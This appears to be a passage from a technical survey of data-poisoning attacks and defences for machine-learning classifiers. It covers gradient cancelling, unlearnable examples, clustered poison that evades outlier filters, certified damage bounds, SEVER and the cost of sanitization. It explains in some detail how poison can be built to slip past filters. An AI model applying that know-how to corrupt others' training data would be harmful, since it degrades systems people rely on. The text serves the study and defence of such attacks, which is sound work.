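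Their own attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), alternates between training the victim network and adjusting the poison. Each adjustment uses an estimate of how the victim's training would respond. A second neural network generates all the poisoned images together, whereas older methods made them one by one. The images keep their correct labels. Against the same convolutional network, TGDA took 75 hours and lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. It lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.5 points, roughly doubling the error rate from about 5% to 10.6%. Most people who found the original network useful would probably keep using it despite the extra errors.

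### Choosing the bad network first

A year later, the same three researchers did far more damage with an attack called gradient cancelling, described in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023). The attacker first makes a bad network by directly altering the weights of a good one to raise its loss, then looks for poison that would lead the developer's training to those weights.

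Training settles where the average gradient over the training data is zero. At the bad weights the clean data has some gradient *g* that isn't zero, so training on clean data alone would move away from them. The attacker needs poison whose average gradient *g*ₚ cancels it:

*g* + ε*g*ₚ = 0

ε is the ratio of poison to clean data, so an ε of 0.03 is a poisoning rate of 2.9%. At that rate, *g*ₚ has to be about 33 times as large as *g* and point in the opposite direction. The attack starts with copies of ordinary training images, keeps their labels, and adjusts their pixels to minimize the length of *g* + ε*g*ₚ. Because the target weights stay fixed, the attacker avoids the intractable problem of working out how the finished weights would respond to a change in the poison.

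But some targets are out of reach. For two-class logistic regression the limit is exact, and the derivation is short. Take the product of the equation with the target weights *w*:

*w*·*g* + ε(*w*·*g*ₚ) = 0

A single poisoned example contributes −*t*/(1 + *e*ᵗ) to *w*·*g*ₚ, where *t* is the model's weighted sum for that example, counted as positive if the model classifies it correctly. However extreme the example is, this quantity never falls below about −0.28, which it reaches when *t* is 1.28. The poison can therefore cancel *w*·*g* only if

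ε ≥ (*w*·*g*) / 0.28

The quantity *w*·*g* is large when the target model is confidently wrong about the clean data, so an attacker needs less poison to produce a model that gives the same wrong answers with less confidence. Lu and colleagues checked this on MNIST by halving all the weights of a bad logistic-regression model, which lowers its confidence without changing its answers. The threshold for ε fell from 1.15 to 0.54. At a poisoning rate of 2.9%, the drop in accuracy grew from 23 points to 44.

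For deep networks, the mathematics gives only a loose lower bound on the amount of poison required. The researchers used the two-class threshold as a rough guide because it predicted their results better. It implied that poison would have to make up between about half and 71% of the training data to produce the bad networks they chose as targets. Smaller amounts still produced part of the intended drop in accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points each attack lowered accuracy by at each poisoning rate.

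| Model and data (clean accuracy) | Label flips, 2.9% | Back-gradient, 2.9% | TGDA, 2.9% | Gradient cancelling, 2.9% | Gradient cancelling, 9.1% | Gradient cancelling, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST (92.4%) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST (99.1%) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 (95.0%) | 0.16 | – | 5.5 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
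| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet (66.7%) | – | – | 4.4 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 |

The losses in the last column are not much larger than those at 9.1%, partly because of the choice of target. The bad version of ResNet-18 was only 21.7 points less accurate than the good one, so even an attack that reproduced it perfectly could lower accuracy by only 21.7 points. A worse target would have allowed larger losses but needed more poison.

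The figures also overstate the attack's strength, because gradient cancelling often gives pixels values outside the range found in the clean images, which an ordinary image file couldn't store. When the researchers clipped the MNIST poison to the normal range, the accuracy loss at 2.9% fell from 9.6 points to 5.9 for the convolutional network and from 23 to 11 for logistic regression. Filters and voting ensembles can reduce the damage further, but they lower accuracy somewhat or take more computing time.

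Even if the ResNet-18 result is accurate, the network still classifies 81% of images correctly at a poisoning rate of 2.9%. Whether this counts as a successful availability attack depends on the user. Someone sorting holiday photographs would hardly care, but a factory that rejects parts based on the network's output might have to switch it off.

### Fresh poison in every batch

Attackers in federated learning can lower accuracy more directly, because they send the server gradients instead of data and can send any gradient they choose. Suppose the honest participants' average gradient is *g* and the attacker supplies 1% of the contributions. If the attacker sends −199*g*, the overall average is 0.99*g* − 1.99*g* = −*g*, and the training step makes the network worse.

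*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) tested whether somebody who can submit only images could do the same. A typical network has far more weights than the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, so most gradients don't correspond to any image. The researchers used gradient inversion to search for images whose gradients came close to a harmful one. Others had developed this technique to reconstruct private training images from their gradients.

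The most effective gradient to imitate shifts each component of the honest average by a multiple of that component's normal variation, and was designed to get past servers that discard suspicious contributions. At a poisoning rate of 1%, imitating it made three of four training runs diverge, which left the network no better than random guessing. Images that imitated a simple reversed gradient slowed training only slightly, if at all, at the same rate.

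This is the most severe result in the literature on poisoning a small share of the training data, but it also relies on the assumptions most favorable to the attacker. The attacker sees the network's weights at every training step and adds new poison to every batch, whereas an ordinary attacker submits data only once. Bouaziz and colleagues call the scenario impractical for now. Their 1% is therefore not comparable with the rates in the table.

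The attack also depended on the training method. Three of the four runs failed under plain gradient descent, but training never diverged under Adam, a popular alternative that normalises the size of each step. The attack did slow training under Adam: with 20% poison aimed at reversing the gradient, the network took 34 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy instead of 4, and that accuracy was 61% instead of 67%. Restricting the poison to images that resemble real ones also weakened the attack.

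The researchers describe their attack as the first to reduce a neural network's accuracy to chance by data poisoning. Zhao and Lao came close with ResNet-50, but the attacker in their experiment controlled all of the new data.

In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) considered it an open question whether such attacks could seriously damage deep networks in practice. The question is still open because gradient cancelling and gradient inversion show that very harmful poison exists, but finding it takes knowledge that outsiders rarely have, such as the network's design and the clean training data.

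Poisoning based on a guess at the target's architecture works only sometimes. On MNIST, TGDA poison that Lu and colleagues built against a convolutional network lowered the accuracy of a different kind of network by 1.5 points, as much as poison built for that network did. Poison built against logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.3 points.

### Making a whole dataset unlearnable

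Unlearnable examples solve a similar two-level problem, except that the developer has no clean data to train on:

choose the changes δᵢ to maximise *L*(*V*, *w*\*)

where *w*\* is the *w* that minimises the average loss on the altered examples (*x*ᵢ + δᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

Each δᵢ must stay within a small limit, so the image *x*ᵢ looks the same to a person and keeps its correct label *y*ᵢ. These changes must not spoil the photographs for viewers, whereas Nelson's dictionary emails could be as strange as the attacker liked.

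Hanxun Huang and colleagues, who introduced the name in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021), used what they called error-minimising noise. They alternated between briefly training a network and adjusting the noise on every image to reduce the network's loss. The noise reduces the loss most easily by indicating the image's label. A developer who trains on these images sees the loss fall quickly, while the network learns to classify them by their noise and ignores the dogs and aeroplanes. New photographs carry no noise, so the network fails on them. In a test by Lu and colleagues, ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimising noise classified only 19.9% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95% after normal training and 10% for random guessing.

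Liam Fowl and colleagues did the opposite in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021). They froze the weights of a trained network and altered each training image to increase the network's loss. Each altered image is an ordinary adversarial example, used as training data. In one version, they pushed each image towards a chosen wrong class. A picture of a dog might then contain faint patterns that the frozen network associates with cats, but still have the label "dog". A new network trained on many such pictures learns to associate those patterns with the label "dog", so it misclassifies real cats.

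Adversarial examples had seemed useless for this kind of poisoning. Huang and colleagues tried images made with 20 small steps of adjustment, and these did not mislead networks during training as error-minimising noise did. According to *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Fowl and colleagues succeeded by increasing the number of steps to 250. So the earlier attempt failed because Huang and colleagues had not optimised the images enough.

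### Noise as a shortcut

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2022), Da Yu and colleagues offered an explanation for why raising the loss and lowering it both work. They found that the noise alone, without the images, was almost linearly separable by class, meaning that a weighted sum of the noise values is enough to tell which label an image has. A network in training tends to learn a rule this simple before anything as complicated as the shape of a dog. The rule is a shortcut because it gives the right answer on the training data for a reason unrelated to what the images show.

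A rough calculation shows how invisible noise can be a strong signal. Suppose every image of a dog has the same pattern added to its 3,072 numbers, shifting each one up or down by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a detector adds up all the numbers, with signs matching the pattern, the noise raises the total by 3,072 × 0.03 ≈ 92. If the original numbers varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, their contribution to the total would typically vary by about 0.25 × √3,072 ≈ 14. Real pixels are not independent, and many methods give each image its own noise, but tiny changes that all point the same way still add up, while the image's own variation largely cancels out.

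Yu and colleagues tested the explanation by making simple linearly separable noise without optimising it against a network, and it worked about as well as more elaborate noise. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* also supports the explanation, since its method constructs the noise using only linear classifiers. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) proposes a more general account based on mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In its experiments, effective noise reduced mutual information, and this reduction accompanied the loss of accuracy. The two accounts seem compatible, because a network that relies on a shortcut needs little information from the image itself.

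### When some of the data stays clean

The shortcut works only if almost every training image contains it. Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on mixtures of clean and unlearnable CIFAR-10 images, using both error-minimising noise and their simplified version of TGDA.

| Share of images that are unlearnable | Accuracy, error-minimising noise | Accuracy, simplified TGDA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
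| 20% | 94.4% | 93.2% |
| 40% | 93.1% | 92.8% |
| 60% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| 80% | 86.9% | 85.8% |
| 100% | 19.9% | 16.7% |

Leaving one image in five clean was enough to restore most of the accuracy. Clean images contain no added noise, so the network can reduce its loss on them only by learning what dogs and aeroplanes look like, and it then applies that knowledge to the test images. At the low rates typical of small-share poisoning, the noise has almost no effect. At 2.9%, it lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 0.19 points, barely more than label flipping did.

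In *When Priors Backfire* (2026), adding unlearnable images to a clean training set improved accuracy only slightly over training on the clean images alone. This is a failure for an attacker who wants to lower accuracy, but not necessarily for somebody who wants to protect their own photographs. The developer gains little from the protected images, roughly as if the owner had withheld them, but people can still look at them.

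An attacker who wants to damage the whole network by poisoning only part of the training data has to account for the clean images that remain. Yu Zhe and Jun Sakuma designed their parameter matching attack (2024) for this case. Like gradient cancelling, it starts with a network built to perform badly. It then makes imperceptible changes to part of the data, chosen so that training on the mixture of poisoned and clean images leads towards that network. They reported that it did more damage than earlier methods when only part of the data was poisoned. The approach makes sense because it optimises for the mixture the developer will train on, whereas error-minimising noise is designed for data with no clean images.

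With the method in *When Priors Backfire*, too, when 10%, 20% or 30% of the images were unlearnable, the network ended up slightly less accurate than if it had trained on the clean images alone. At higher shares, even this method's images helped the network a little. The paper is mainly about how poorly unlearnable examples protect against a developer who starts from a pretrained network. Such a network already recognises useful features of images, so it relies less on the shortcut.

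### Removing the shortcut

A developer who suspects that a dataset is unlearnable can try to destroy the noise, for instance with adversarial training. If this training alters the images by as much as the noise does, it can overwrite the noise and make the shortcut unreliable. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022), Shaopeng Fu and colleagues responded with noise designed to withstand adversarial training. They added a third level to the optimisation, so that the noise has to keep the loss low even after the worst alteration of a given size. The developer can respond with larger alterations, but still faces the usual drawbacks of adversarial training.

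Compression takes much less computation. In a 2023 paper, Zhuoran Liu, Zhengyu Zhao and Martha Larson converted training images to greyscale or saved them as heavily compressed JPEG files, an approach they called image shortcut squeezing. JPEG discards fine detail that people barely notice, including much of the noise, and greyscale removes noise that depends on colour. Both also remove some real information, which matters more for identifying birds by their plumage than for reading handwriting. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) uses a third approach, training on altered versions of each image.

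*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* reports that its own noise is less effective against the best defences, but that these defences moderately reduce accuracy on clean datasets. A developer who applied them routinely would lose accuracy even if no attack ever came. It seems better to train a small network on a sample first, test it on a few hundred fresh photographs, and compress the images only if the network fails.

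The prospects are worse for data owners. They have to choose the noise before they publish and cannot change copies that a company has already downloaded, while the company can wait for better countermeasures. Critics have said that the technique offers "a false sense of security", which seems right for photographs that will stay online for years.

Methods that disrupt unlearnable noise don't necessarily help against small-share poisoning. Lu and colleagues tested MaxUp, a defence that creates several randomly altered copies of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. On MNIST, TGDA did the same damage to both neural networks with MaxUp as without it. That attack's poison doesn't rely on a shortcut that a little extra noise can remove.

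### Would anyone deploy a network this bad?

One objection to this research is that developers normally test a network before they use it, so a badly damaged network would never reach its users. Cinà and colleagues make this argument in their survey about outsourced training, where a customer hands over data and an untrusted company returns a trained network. The customer can measure the network's accuracy on examples that the company has never seen, and a network with low overall accuracy would fail that test. The survey concludes that attacks of this kind aren't feasible in this setting.

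The argument also applies to developers who train a network themselves, if they have clean test data and know roughly what accuracy to expect. A test set of 1,000 images is enough to make the 5.5-point loss from TGDA obvious, because the standard error of the accuracy estimate is about 0.7 points for a network that is right 95% of the time. Bouaziz and colleagues found that early stopping, in which the developer tests the network on validation data during training and keeps the version that scored best, limited the damage from their attack.

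Developers often don't know what accuracy to expect, though. Gradient cancelling reduced ResNet-34's accuracy on TinyImageNet from 66.7% to 53.4% at a poisoning rate of 2.9%. A developer with a new dataset of similar difficulty and no earlier result to compare with might well conclude that the task was hard and deploy the network anyway.

Continual retraining is a bigger gap in the argument. Muñoz-González and colleagues give the example of PDFRate, an online service that scans PDF files for malware and lets users report whether its verdict was right. A malicious user could gradually degrade the detector by giving wrong feedback. Suppose such a service retrains every week and rejects any update that scores more than one point below the current version. An attacker who lowered the score by 0.9 points a week would never trigger the rule, and the detector would lose nine points in ten weeks.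 Comparing each update with a fixed reference would catch this, but malware changes, so the operator would have to work out how much of the decline was natural.

Validation data can also contain poison, because many developers collect one large dataset and set aside a random part of it for testing. When only a small share of the data is poisoned, this hides very little of the accuracy loss. In the ResNet-18 example, the network's true accuracy was 81.2%. If 2.9% of the validation images were also poisoned and the network classified every poisoned image as labelled, its measured accuracy would still be only 81.8%.

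Validation on a random split of the data could completely fail to reveal unlearnable examples. If every image in the collection has the noise, so do the images set aside for validation, and the shortcut can work as well on them as on the training data. The developer might see excellent accuracy until someone uses the network on ordinary photographs. The only way to discover the problem sooner is to test on images from another source.

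An attack can still succeed if the poisoned network fails its test. The developer has paid for a training run and has nothing to deploy, and must now find the poison or collect new data. In the meantime, users must keep using the old version, and an old malware detector gets less useful every week.

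## Outliers in the training data and the cost of removing them

Developers searching for poisoned examples in a large dataset often start with outliers, because a few examples far from the rest can change a fitted model substantially.

Suppose a sensor returns 99 readings of 10 and one of 10,000. The mean is 109.9, about eleven times each good reading, but the median is still 10. The mean is the value *m* that minimises the sum of squared distances, Σ(*x*ᵢ − *m*)², so each reading pulls on it in proportion to its distance. The median minimises Σ|*x*ᵢ − *m*|, so each reading pulls on it equally, whatever its distance. Raising the bad reading to ten million would leave the median at 10.

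Many classifiers are sensitive to outliers, as the mean is. A linear support vector machine (SVM) computes a weighted sum of features, *w*·*x*, and its training minimises the penalty max(0, 1 − *y*(*w*·*x*)), where the label *y* is +1 or −1. An example that the SVM gets wrong adds −*yx* to the gradient, so doubling the size of *x* doubles its effect on the weights. A distant example with the right label usually has no penalty and therefore no effect, so the dangerous outliers are the mislabelled ones. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) write in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that a single poisoned example can in some cases change an undefended model by any amount.

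### How much contamination an estimate can survive

Statisticians study this problem with the contamination model, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964. The data come from a mixture

(1 − ε)*P* + ε*Q*

where *P* is the genuine distribution and *Q* can be anything at all. An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest ε at which some choice of *Q* can push the estimate as far as the attacker likes. For the mean it is effectively zero, since one reading is enough however many good ones there are. For the median it is one half.

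Contamination below an estimator's breakdown point can still shift the estimate, but only by a limited amount. If 3% of the readings are infinitely large, the median rises to the value that exceeds 0.5/0.97, or 51.5%, of the genuine ones. For normally distributed readings, this makes the median only 0.039 standard deviations too high. But if an attacker shifts the median of each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by that much, the total shift is 0.039 × √3,072, or about 2.2 standard deviations. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021) point out in *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses* that the error of many traditional robust estimators grows with the square root of the number of dimensions in this way.

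These ideas apply only partly to neural networks. Accuracy is bounded, so the breakdown point would have to be redefined, for example as the poisoning rate at which accuracy falls to chance. Experiments don't give a single figure for this rate, because an attacker who can add fresh poison to every batch needs far less of it than one who submits data only once. Pixel values are also limited to a fixed range, so an image can't contain the equivalent of a reading of 10,000. A large network can often memorise a few odd examples without changing its other answers, which may be why label flipping has so little effect.

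Neural network training shares the weakness of averages because each step follows an average of gradients. A dishonest participant in federated learning exploits this.

### Relabelling the points farthest from the boundary

Paracha, Arshad and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-Oriented Poisoning Attack*, tested how mislabelled examples far from the boundaries between classes affect six standard algorithms. The attacker knows the dataset and the type of algorithm but can't see the victim's model, so they train a substitute of the same type. They then find the training examples farthest from the substitute's class boundaries and change their labels, at poisoning rates from 5% to 25%. These examples are outliers only in a loose sense, because an example far from a boundary may be typical of its class.

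The researchers used MNIST, a set of 603 skin-lesion images called ISIC, and Iris, a small table of measurements of three flower species. The largest losses were on Iris.

| Algorithm | Accuracy lost on Iris, 15% poison | Accuracy lost on Iris, 25% poison | False-positive rate on Iris (clean, 15%, 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 56.1 points | 36.8 points | 5.7%, 40.5%, 32.5% |
| *k*-nearest neighbours | 22.8 points | 40.4 points | 2.7%, 17.1%, 31.6% |
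| Random forest | 17.5 points | – | – |
| Decision tree | 12.3 points | 31.6 points | – |

The attack had little effect on the other two algorithms, an SVM and a small neural network, except that the neural network failed on Iris with 15% poison. With 25% poison, the decision tree's accuracy fell by 15 points on MNIST and 18 on the skin lesions. The random forest's accuracy on the lesions fell from 87% to 61%, with a false-positive rate of about 2%. On MNIST, its accuracy was 82% and its false-positive rate was about 9%.

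Some of this pattern is expected from the sensor example. Gaussian naive Bayes summarises each class by the mean and variance of every feature, and mislabelled distant points distort both. A decision tree checks only whether a feature is above or below some threshold, so an extreme value counts no more than a moderate one. A random forest also combines the predictions of many trees, which cancels out some of their errors.

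The exact figures are less reliable. Iris normally has 150 flowers (the paper lists 170), and with a quarter of them held out for testing, one misclassified flower lowers accuracy by about 2.5 points. Oddly, naive Bayes apparently lost more accuracy at 15% poison than at 25%. Another table in the paper shows *k*-nearest neighbours, with *k* set to 5, losing only about 5 points at 15% poison instead of 22.8. The false-positive rates are also hard to compare with those of a spam filter, since Paracha and colleagues say they measure how many outliers are misclassified. The journal version, *Outlier-oriented poisoning attack* (2025), repeats the accuracy figures for 15% poison in its abstract but leaves out the false-positive rates.

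The paper also doesn't compare the attack with simpler ones, so it is unclear how much the choice of distant points matters. The lead author's doctoral thesis, *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning* (Paracha, 2025), does include random relabelling, though on defended models. At 20% poisoning, a defended random forest correctly recognised 84% of the images of each MNIST digit on average after outlier-oriented poisoning, and 83% after random relabelling. The number of wrong labels may therefore matter more than which examples have them.

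### Filters that look for outliers

Sanitization means removing suspicious examples from the data before training. The defender scores every example by how unusual it is and discards those with the highest scores. Koh and colleagues studied five versions. In the table, *c* is the average of all examples with the same label as *x*, and *c*′ is the average of the other class.

| Filter | Score for an example *x* |
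|---|---|
| Class centre | ‖*x* − *c*‖, its distance from the centre of its class |
| Slab | the size of (*c* − *c*′)·(*x* − *c*), which counts only distance along the line between the two centres |
| Nearest neighbours | its distance from the fifth-closest example |
| Training loss | its loss under a model trained on the unfiltered data |
| Singular values | the length of the part of *x* outside the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data |

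In Koh and colleagues' experiments, five common filters defeated every existing attack, but those attacks did not take the filters into account. The researchers then designed poisoned data to get past all five.

The attacks evaded these filters partly by placing the poisoned examples in tight clusters. A poisoned example with five others beside it is very close to its fifth-nearest neighbour, however far the cluster is from the rest of the data. Clustering also helps against the training-loss filter, because a model reduces its total loss more by fitting a cluster than by fitting one stray point. The singular-value filter may treat the direction of a large enough cluster as one of the main directions of the data. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

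Clustering the poisoned points barely weakens the attack. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two-class SVMs and logistic regression, poison at two locations, one for each label, can produce any model that the same amount of scattered poison could. The proof assumes that the filter is fixed and that the region it permits for each class is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it.

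Clustering doesn't fool the class-centre and slab filters, since a small amount of poison barely moves the centres. For these, the attacker treats the filter as a constraint:

choose *D*ₚ to maximise the model's loss on test data, with every example in *D*ₚ inside the region that the filter permits

This is the two-level problem from the previous section with a limit on where the poison can go. The fastest way to solve it is to choose a bad model first and then find poison that produces it, as gradient cancelling later did. The attacker can also require the poison to have low loss under the bad model. If the attack succeeds, the victim's model fits the poison well, so the training-loss filter won't flag it.

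With three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, and filters that removed 5% of each class from the training data, the attack raised the error rate of a spam filter trained on Enron emails from 3% to 24%. On IMDB film reviews, the error rate of a classifier that separates positive from negative reviews rose from 12% to 29%. About 30% of the Enron training emails were spam, so a spam filter that let everything through would have an error rate of about 30%, not much higher than the poisoned filter's 24%. An earlier version of one of the attacks, which did not cluster its poison, raised the error rate to at most 11% against the training-loss and singular-value filters.

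The attacker in these tests knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method. Without the test data, the strongest attack still caused a 19% error rate on the Enron emails. When the defender used a different loss function or stopped training early, the training-loss filter greatly reduced the damage, but the other four filters did not. So keeping the details of training secret helps a defender only if they use the training-loss filter.

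These results are for linear models. Koh and colleagues left open whether the attacks would work as well on neural networks, where a different random start can make the same poison fail. Some evidence suggests that filters perform poorly on neural networks too. *Witches' Brew* (2020) describes an integrity attack on networks trained on CIFAR-10. Of the 500 images an outlier filter removed, 248 were poisoned and 252 were clean. Removing 500 at random would have caught 200 poisoned images. One possible reason is that malicious examples with similar representations often produce very different gradients, as *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) notes. An example's position may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on training.

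### A limit on the damage

Testing a filter against known attacks can't rule out a stronger attack. Steinhardt and colleagues found a way to bound the damage that any possible attack could do against a given filter. Their analysis assumes *n* clean examples, ε*n* poisoned ones, and a filter that permits only examples in some region *F*.

1. With enough data, the model's average loss on new inputs is close to its average loss on the clean training data.
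2. A loss is never negative, so adding the poison's loss can only raise the total. The total is therefore an upper limit on the clean loss.
3. For any fixed weights *w*, the worst the attacker can do is to put all the poison at the one point in *F* with the highest loss.

Since training picks the weights with the lowest total loss, the final model's loss is at most, for any *w* the defender cares to try,

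average clean loss at *w* + ε × (highest loss at *w* of any point in *F*)

If some model *w* has an average clean loss of 0.05 and no permitted point has a loss above 1, then adding 3% poisoned data can raise the loss to at most 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. Every misclassified input has a hinge loss of at least 1 in an SVM, so the error rate is also at most 8%. A stricter filter shrinks the set *F* of permitted points and lowers this bound.

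Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender an unrealistic advantage, a filter based on the true class centres. For an SVM that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, the upper bound on the error rate was 7%, even with 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. For photographs of dogs and fish, it was 10%. No attack they tried raised either error rate above 4%. But on the IMDB reviews, their attack raised the error rate from 12% to 23% with only 3% poisoned data, even though the defender had the same advantage. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, which gives an attacker many ways to construct poisoned examples that pass the filter.

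A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that may already contain poison, which can distort the estimates enough for the poison to escape removal. In the sensor example, a common rule discards readings more than three standard deviations from the mean. With one reading of 10,000 among 99 readings of 10, the bad reading is almost ten standard deviations from the mean, so the rule discards it. With 11 bad readings and 89 good ones, the mean rises to 1,109 and the standard deviation to 3,126. The bad readings are then only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule keeps them all.

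The same thing happened to the digit classifier. When Steinhardt and colleagues calculated the centres from the poisoned data, an attacker with 30% poison could move a centre sideways, which rotated the slab and let in points far outside the original limits. The error rate rose to 40%. The classifier was still safe at 5% poison or less. A defender can avoid the problem by fitting the filter to clean data that the attacker can't alter, as in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019).

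The ceiling has other limits. It requires a convex loss, which has no false minima where training could get stuck, so it doesn't cover neural networks. Calculating it requires clean data, so it is useful for comparing filters at the design stage but isn't a guarantee for a finished system. It also assumes that the filter doesn't delete any clean examples that matter. That is a big assumption, because each filter that Steinhardt and colleagues illustrated had a threshold strict enough to discard 30% of the clean data.

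### Training methods that tolerate outliers

Another approach is to replace the average loss in training with a measure that is less sensitive to outliers. The simplest version is a trimmed loss, in which the developer trains a model, sets aside the examples with the highest losses, retrains on the rest, and repeats until the selection stops changing. This assumes that the model fits poisoned examples worse than genuine ones and that the developer knows roughly how much poison to expect. Koh and colleagues' attack breaks the first assumption by creating poisoned examples that the model fits well.

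In federated learning, a server can take the median of the participants' gradients for each weight instead of the mean, which prevents a dishonest minority from changing the model arbitrarily. The method assumes that most participants are honest and that their gradients are similar. Even when both assumptions hold, small errors in each weight can add up over millions of weights. Bouaziz and colleagues' most effective poison exploited the same kind of weakness.

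SEVER, which Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2018, uses all the gradients together. The developer trains a model as usual and calculates the gradient of each training example at the final weights. The developer then finds the direction in which these gradients vary most, removes the examples that lie farthest out along it, retrains the model and repeats the process.

The reasoning behind SEVER is that poison can't move an average very far without also increasing the variance. If a share ε of the examples moves the average gradient by δ, their own gradients must lie about δ/ε from the rest. That adds roughly

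ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance in that direction. Suppose the genuine gradients have a variance of 1 in every direction. If 1% poison moves the average by 1, it adds about 100 to the variance, which is impossible to miss. To stay hidden, the poison must keep δ²/ε near 1, which limits δ to about √ε, or 0.17 for 3% poison. This limit doesn't grow with the number of dimensions, whereas the coordinate-by-coordinate median in the earlier example could be off by 2.2.

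Clustering doesn't help the attacker against SEVER, because a distant cluster creates a direction of high variance. The singular-value filter can miss such a cluster, since it removes only what lies outside the main directions. Koh and colleagues wrote that SEVER appeared more robust than many traditional alternatives, but they hadn't attacked it and thought somebody should. SEVER's guarantee is weaker for neural networks. It can lead training to a point where the genuine gradient is small, but a deep network has many such points, and some are bad models. SEVER also needs a separate gradient for every example, which takes a lot of computation and memory when each gradient has millions of entries.

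SEVER assumes that genuine gradients vary by a limited amount in every direction. A small group of genuine examples that all pull the model in the same direction would break this assumption, and SEVER cannot distinguish such a group from poison.

### What the filters throw away

Suppose a company trains a spam filter on 100,000 emails, of which 500 are legitimate messages in Welsh and nearly all the rest are in English. Sanitization that removes the most unusual 5% would discard 5,000 emails, quite possibly including all 500 in Welsh. If Welsh makes up the same share of future mail, getting every Welsh email wrong would lower overall accuracy by only half a point. The company might never notice, but for its Welsh-speaking customers the filter would be useless, just as it would be after a successful availability attack. (The deployed filter would also meet every Welsh email as an unfamiliar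 input, which causes trouble of its own.)

When poison is rare, most of what such a filter removes is harmless. This is the base-rate problem again, except that the false positives are now training examples. If 100 of the 100,000 emails are poisoned and the filter catches them all, 98% of the 5,000 emails it discards are genuine. If there is no attack, all 5,000 are genuine.

Robust methods can have the same effect without deleting anything. Suppose 97 of 100 participants in federated learning send a gradient of 0 for some weight, while the other three, hospitals that treat a rare disease, send 50. If the server averages the gradients, it gets 1.5 and the model gradually learns about the disease, but if it takes the median, it gets 0 and the model learns nothing about it.

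Rare classes are also the easiest to poison. A median can withstand contamination of up to one half, but an attacker could reach that share of the Welsh emails with only 500 messages, about 0.5% of the whole dataset. Relaxing the filter to protect rare examples therefore leaves them exposed to fairly small attacks, while tightening it may delete them. An attacker could also exploit the filter directly. Koh and colleagues mention that poison might cause a defender to throw out particularly good clean examples, though they did not test this.

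There are few good measurements of how much removing outliers harms a model. In an October 2025 thesis, Paracha compared a method that deletes suspicious examples with one that relabels them and with SecureLearn, a new defence that also corrects labels and then adds a form of adversarial training. With the deletion method, the accuracy of a small neural network fell to about 52% on both Iris and MNIST once the poisoning rate passed 10%. Paracha attributes this to the deletions leaving the network too little data to learn from.

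That explanation is plausible for Iris, but MNIST has 70,000 images, and losing a tenth or a fifth of them shouldn't halve a network's accuracy. The detailed results for the deletion method are also identical on the two datasets to two decimal places, which suggests a mistake. SecureLearn detected between 45% and 100% of the poison, depending on the model, dataset and attack, and Paracha reports an average accuracy loss of 3%. None of these figures separates rare examples from common ones, so they don't show which kind loses more accuracy.

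Relabelling keeps the data but can still harm rare examples. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning and its defences, describes a method that gives every training example the most common label among its nearest neighbours. This repairs scattered label flips. But if most emails that resemble a Welsh newsletter are foreign-language spam, the method relabels the newsletter as spam.

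Trusted data would help if the developer had enough of it. Koh and colleagues consider it an open question whether a small trusted set can stop attackers without also rejecting clean examples that don't resemble it. A trusted set of 1,000 emails drawn at random from the company's mail would contain only about five in Welsh. RONI, which rejects messages that cause errors on a test set, depends on trusted data in the same way.

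Arrival times can also help identify poisoned data. Gabriela Cretu and colleagues, who introduced the term "data sanitization" to machine learning in 2008, reasoned that an attack would appear only in short stretches of a long training period. A filter based on this assumption would have drawn attention to the burst of ransomware variants on VirusTotal. But it would also flag legitimate messages, such as the first emails about a new product or an election, and a patient attacker could evade it by spreading the poison over months.

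Whether to filter depends partly on how often attacks happen. If a filter always lowers accuracy by half a point but prevents a 20-point loss during an attack, it raises average accuracy only when the system is under attack more than 2.5% of the time. If the attacker has designed the poison to pass the filter, the filter might prevent a loss of only 4 points, and the threshold rises to 12.5%. Developers can measure the lost accuracy beforehand by training with and without the filter on data they have good reason to trust, then comparing the errors for each kind of input. They can also have someone check what the filter removes before deleting it. That is manageable for 5,000 emails, but a filter that removes 5% of a million images would leave 50,000 to check.

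## Floods of unusual inputs in a deployed system

An attacker who can't alter the training data can still send unusual inputs to the deployed model. MITRE ATLAS lists a technique called spamming with chaff data, in which the attacker sends harmless inputs that trigger the model's detections, and analysts waste time reviewing and correcting these false detections. The model may still catch real threats as well as it did before, but the analysts run out of time to act on its alarms.

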